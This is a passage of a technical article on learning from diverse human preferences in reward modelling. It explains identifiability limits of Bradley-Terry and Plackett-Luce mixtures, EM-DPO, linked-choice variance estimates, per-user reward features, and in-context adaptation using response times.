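The problem doesn't require an even split. Suppose 60% of users follow the Bradley-Terry model with one reward function and 40% follow it with the exact opposite. If a user of the first kind picks an option with probability p, a user of the second kind picks it with probability 1 − p, so the pooled rate is

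0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p

Now suppose only 20% of users have the first reward function and the other 80% are indifferent. The pooled rate is 0.2p + 0.8 × 0.5, which equals the rate from the 60/40 split for every pair. Pooled pairwise data therefore can't distinguish a 40% minority that wants the opposite from an 80% majority that is indifferent.

### How many options people must rank

Rankings don't always solve the problem either. In *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016) studied when rankings determine the groups behind them, assuming that each group follows the Plackett-Luce model used in the banana study. They call a mixture identifiable if no other set of groups and shares, apart from the same groups renamed, would produce the same rankings with the same frequencies.

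They prove that M groups are not identifiable if people rank 2M − 1 options or fewer, so rankings of three options can fail to identify two groups. The following numbers come from the construction in their proof.

| | Share of users | How often they rank A first |
|---|---|---|
| Population X, group 1 | 70% | 40% |
| Population X, group 2 | 30% | 80% |
| Population Y, group 1 | 20% | 20% |
| Population Y, group 2 | 80% | 60% |

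Every user in populations X and Y values B and C equally. Both populations rank A first 52% of the time, second 29% and last 19%, with B and C in either order equally often. But everyone in X likes A best, while a fifth of users in Y like it least. Even unlimited full rankings of the three options would not show whether a population includes the users who like A least.

With four options, two groups are always identifiable. For larger numbers, Myers and colleagues rely on another theorem from the same paper, under which rankings of K options are generically enough to recover M groups if

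M ≤ ⌊(K − 2)/2⌋!

The brackets mean rounding down, and the exclamation mark is a factorial. Zhao and colleagues state the result for K of at least 6.

| Options in each ranking, K | Groups covered, M |
|---|---|
| 6 | 2 |
| 7 | 2 |
| 8 | 6 |
| 10 | 24 |

"Generically" means that exceptions exist, but a population whose scores and shares were drawn at random from a continuous distribution would have zero probability of being one. Populations X and Y depend on that kind of coincidence, since every user in them values B and C exactly equally. A population close to an exception can still require an enormous number of rankings to recover its scores and shares, because the competing explanations predict almost the same data.

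The condition is also sufficient but not necessary. With four options, the formula would allow only one group, although two are identifiable. Eight options generically identify six groups, but identifying six groups in the strict sense would need at least twelve options.

Participants in the banana study ranked six recordings at a time because six is the smallest number that the theorem's formula allows for two users. The theorem originally covered a fixed set of K options that everybody ranks in full. Myers and colleagues extended it to rankings of K options drawn from a larger set so that they could choose their questions from 351 movements.

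The case against pairwise choices rests on constructed populations whose separate users can't be recovered from such choices. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) confirms that such populations exist however many options there are, and its theorem also covers rankings of three options at a time. These are worst cases and don't show that pairwise choices fail for most populations.

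Still, researchers have interpreted groups that the data may not determine. Zhao and colleagues discuss an analysis of an Irish election that fitted four voting blocs to rankings of five candidates. Four blocs are not identifiable from rankings of five candidates, and the generic result requires at least six, so a different set of blocs might explain the same votes equally well.

### One choice among three answers

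Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue that having each user pick the best of three answers can be enough to recover how preferences vary between users. This is easier than ranking six long chatbot answers, which few people would want to do. They assume that each user's reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the weights vary between users, and that each of infinitely many users makes a single choice.

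When users choose between two answers, the distribution of weights is not identifiable. If half the users have some set of weights and the other half have the same weights with the signs reversed, every pair splits 50/50, whatever the weights are. When users choose among three answers, a theorem from econometrics guarantees that the distribution is identifiable under mild conditions, provided that the features vary enough between questions.

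In a small example, three answers have lengths of −1, 0 and 1. The reward is β times the length for half the users and −β times the length for the other half. When users choose between two answers, every pair splits evenly for any β. When they choose among all three, the share who pick the middle answer is 33% if β is 0, 24% if β is 1 and 5% if β is 3. Adding the third answer therefore makes it possible to measure how far apart the users are.

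This result is consistent with the failure of rankings with populations X and Y. In that case, each option could have any score, and the construction needed one option to score differently from the others, which all tied. When scores are weighted sums of features and the features vary freely, that pattern can't hold for every set of three answers.

The same assumption also makes pairwise choices more informative than the proof suggests. If there are finitely many types of user and the features vary continuously, unlimited pairwise data determine the types and their shares, with one exception. Two equally large groups with exactly opposite preferences can be replaced by indifferent users without changing the data, as in the 60/40 example. Developers who knew that no two types were exact opposites, perhaps because everyone values accuracy, could in principle recover the types from pairs. The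 harder problem for language models is that developers don't start with a list of the right features.

### Sorting annotators by expectation-maximisation

Chidambaram and colleagues also propose EM-DPO, a way to find the groups. It applies expectation-maximisation, a standard method for fitting mixture models, to direct preference optimisation. The developers choose how many groups to look for, and the algorithm trains one policy for each.

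The algorithm first calculates how likely each annotator is to belong to each type, given the current policies:

P(type k, given her choices) ∝ share of type k × product over her choices of P(choice under policy k)

It then sets each type's share to the average of these probabilities over all annotators. Next, it retrains each type's policy on everyone's choices, weighting each annotator's choices by her probability of belonging to that type. It then repeats the whole cycle.

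Suppose two types of annotator are equally common, and one annotator makes three choices. The first type's policy gives those choices probabilities of 80%, 70% and 60%, and the second type's policy gives them 20%, 30% and 40%. The products are 0.336 and 0.024, so the probability that she belongs to the first type is 0.336 / (0.336 + 0.024), or about 93%. After her first choice alone, the probability would have been 80%.

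The calculation requires a record of which choices came from the same annotator. If each annotator made only one pairwise choice, the algorithm still returns groups, but other groups may fit the data just as well. Chidambaram and colleagues report that choices among three answers worked better than choices between two in their experiments, as their theory predicts.

The starting point matters too. The published algorithm starts all the policies as copies of one model, with equal shares. Every annotator then belongs equally to every type, so only randomness in training can make the policies diverge. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* objects more broadly that expectation-maximisation adds a lot of complexity and has no guarantees.

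To get a single final policy, Chidambaram and colleagues minimise the largest regret of any group. A group's regret is the gap between the reward it gets from that policy and the reward its own policy would give it. Using regret avoids MaxMin-RLHF's problem with the arbitrary zero of each group's scores, but it doesn't solve the problem of comparing points between groups.

### Two choices from the same person

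Linking just two choices from each user would be enough to distinguish the three populations in the table. The last row shows that, among users who pick A over B, the share who also pick B over C is 100%, 0% or 50%, depending on the population.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* uses such links to measure disagreement. It proves that the usual kinds of estimator cannot recover the variance of users' reward differences from anonymous choices, but that pairs of choices by the same person make this possible. The idea is easiest to see if people answer the same question twice:

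variance between users = P(one person picks A both times) − P(picks A)²

In the earlier example where A wins 60% of choices, a person asked the same question twice would pick A both times with probability 0.36 if the cause is noise and 0.60 if it is disagreement. Subtracting 0.36 gives a variance of 0 for noise and 0.24 for disagreement. A network trained on linked answers to different questions can estimate how often the two answers would match, so nobody has to answer a question twice.

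The paper uses the variance to correct direct preference optimisation. In one simulation, the options were positions on a ring of 40, and three equally common types of user had as their favourites the centre and the positions 10 steps to either side. The two outer favourites had a higher average reward than the centre, but ordinary training favoured the centre. The corrected training favoured the outer two. The users were simulated and the options were simple, but the result shows that a small amount of linking can change which option wins, even when developers want one policy for everybody.

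### Learning features that users share

Predicting what a particular person wants takes more than two choices. Barreto and colleagues reduce the number by assuming that people differ only in how much they care about a common set of qualities:

r(question, answer, user) = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + …

The banana study used the same formula with features the researchers wrote by hand. Here a network learns the features from all the raters' choices, along with each rater's weights. When a new user arrives, the developers freeze the features and fit only her weights. That is an ordinary classification problem, and Barreto and colleagues say a few of her choices are enough to solve it reliably.

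A new user's weights may differ from every rater's, so she doesn't have to belong to an existing group. But if she cares about something that no combination of the features captures, more choices won't help.

In experiments with language models, a reward that takes the user into account had a larger advantage over a single reward when there were more raters and when the raters disagreed more. The accompanying theory implies that if all raters agree, such a reward can need more data and be no better.

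They also derive a bound on how far a model's loss on the training data can be from its loss on the whole population. With m raters who each make n choices, the main term of the bound is proportional to

√( (variation within raters / n + variation between raters) / m )

Collecting more choices from the same raters shrinks only the first part, so the error never disappears unless the number of raters grows. Suppose the two kinds of variation are equal and the developers can collect 10,000 choices. The main term is about seven times larger with 100 raters making 100 choices each than with 10,000 raters making one each.

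The bound only measures how well the training loss represents the population. Although it seems to favour collecting one choice per person, it doesn't show that a model could achieve a low loss from such data. With only one choice from each person, it would be very hard to learn what any of them wants. In practice, developers need many raters to represent the population and several choices from each to tell them apart.

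### Adapting from examples without retraining

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) gives a new user's choices as examples to a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The transformer uses these examples to predict her next choice, without any change to its weights.

They claim that choices alone are not enough for this, even with unlimited examples. Their proof is for a simplified, one-layer network that averages the examples and then applies a fixed linear formula. Suppose two answers always differ by one unit of a single feature. A user with weight 1 picks the answer with the higher value 73% of the time, and a user with weight 3 picks it 95% of the time. In the network's average, the second user's signal is only about twice as strong as the first's. A formula tuned to the first user therefore gives the second a weight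 of 1.96 instead of 3, and predicts that the second user picks the higher answer 88% of the time instead of 95%. With many features, such errors can change which of two answers the network predicts a user will prefer.

The limit shown by the theorem comes from the network it considers rather than from one person's pairwise choices. If a user follows the Bradley-Terry model, her choice rates determine her reward differences exactly, and a network that could apply a nonlinear formula would recover them.

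Sun and colleagues fix the problem by adding response times. In the psychological model they use, people decide faster when they prefer one option more strongly, and

reward difference = ½ × average choice / average response time

where a choice counts as +1 or −1. In the example above, the average choice is 0.46 for the first user and 0.91 for the second, and the average times are 0.23 and 0.15 in the model's units. The formula then returns the correct differences of 1 and 3.

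The researchers tested the method on simulated users and on data from 42 real people, who had each made 60 to 200 choices between two lotteries. Each lottery gave the person one of two foods at random. The researchers held out a small group of participants and treated it as one new type of user. The table shows how often a GPT-2 model predicted that group's choices correctly.

| Examples from the new type | Choices only | Choices and response times |
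|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.1% | 60.5% |
| 8 | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| 16 | 63.1% | 70.5% |

With 16 examples, adding response times to the model improved its accuracy by 7 points, but this doesn't measure the gain over a single reward for everyone. The model also received each participant's ratings of the foods, from −10 to 10, as part of its description of the options. These ratings already contained most of what distinguishes one person's taste in food from another's, and the examples mainly had to show how the group dealt with risk. A chatbot user who supplied only 16 choices would give the model much less information.

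Sun and colleagues acknowledge that response times may be hard to collect. A slow response may also just reflect the time needed to read long answers.

### Sorting real raters into groups

Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, tried clustering people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a reward model together with an embedding for each rater, a list of 16 numbers that represents the rater's tastes. They then split 21 raters into two groups by the similarity of their embeddings and fitted a separate reward to each group.

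The single reward predicted 52.1% of choices correctly, and the two group rewards predicted 53.2% and 52.7%. The gain of about one point is small, and all three models were barely better than guessing. Xu and colleagues reached 63% with a single reward on human choices between Reddit summaries, so the models here were probably too weak to show much about the raters. Shashidhar and colleagues describe their work as preliminary.

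The 21 raters supplied far more data than an ordinary user would. They came from a larger dataset in which 40 raters averaged almost 2,000 training choices each. The study didn't test new users, who would first need to be assigned to a group.

The number of choices needed to assign a new user to a group depends on how well the group rewards predict her choices. Suppose there are two groups, and developers show her only pairs on which their rewards disagree, then assign her to the group that matches most of her choices. If her own group's reward correctly predicts her choice on 80% of these pairs, three choices are enough to assign her correctly about 90% of the time. If it predicts only 55%, the same accuracy takes about 160 choices. Clustering can therefore work with very few choices from each new user when the groups differ sharply, but it becomes impractical when they differ slightly.

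### The cost of knowing the user

All these methods need more data per person than a single reward does. Developers must either ask each rater for several choices, which leaves fewer raters for the same budget, or pay for more choices overall. Separate rewards also take extra training and storage, while reward features need only one short list of weights per user.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* considers a dataset with more than three user types, in which someone of every type labels every pair. It proves that, even with this complete information, any direct training loss that reliably finds the policy with the highest average reward has to discard all the pairs on which the types disagree. To use those pairs, developers would have to fit a reward to each type and average the rewards.

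Linking a rater's choices also affects her privacy, even if her number doesn't identify her. If the choices concern health or politics, the linked set can reveal much more about her than any single choice. Developers can limit the exposure by linking no more choices than they need. The variance correction works with two choices per person, and developers who use a clustering method could keep the group rewards and delete the individual records. But reward features require developers to keep a returning user's weights, which describe her tastes.

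Separating data by user also requires assuming that each person wants one thing, which is partly why Myers and colleagues decided against it. If someone wants short answers at work and long ones at home, her choices can split 50/50 on every pair, and a reward fitted to her choices alone would then be the same as one fitted to the choices of someone who is indifferent.

If a user wants different things in two sessions, linking choices by session instead of by person would separate her two sets of wishes, though each session would contain fewer choices. An in-context model could instead use only her most recent choices. MiCRo can reweight its rewards for each request, but someone has to describe what the user wants.
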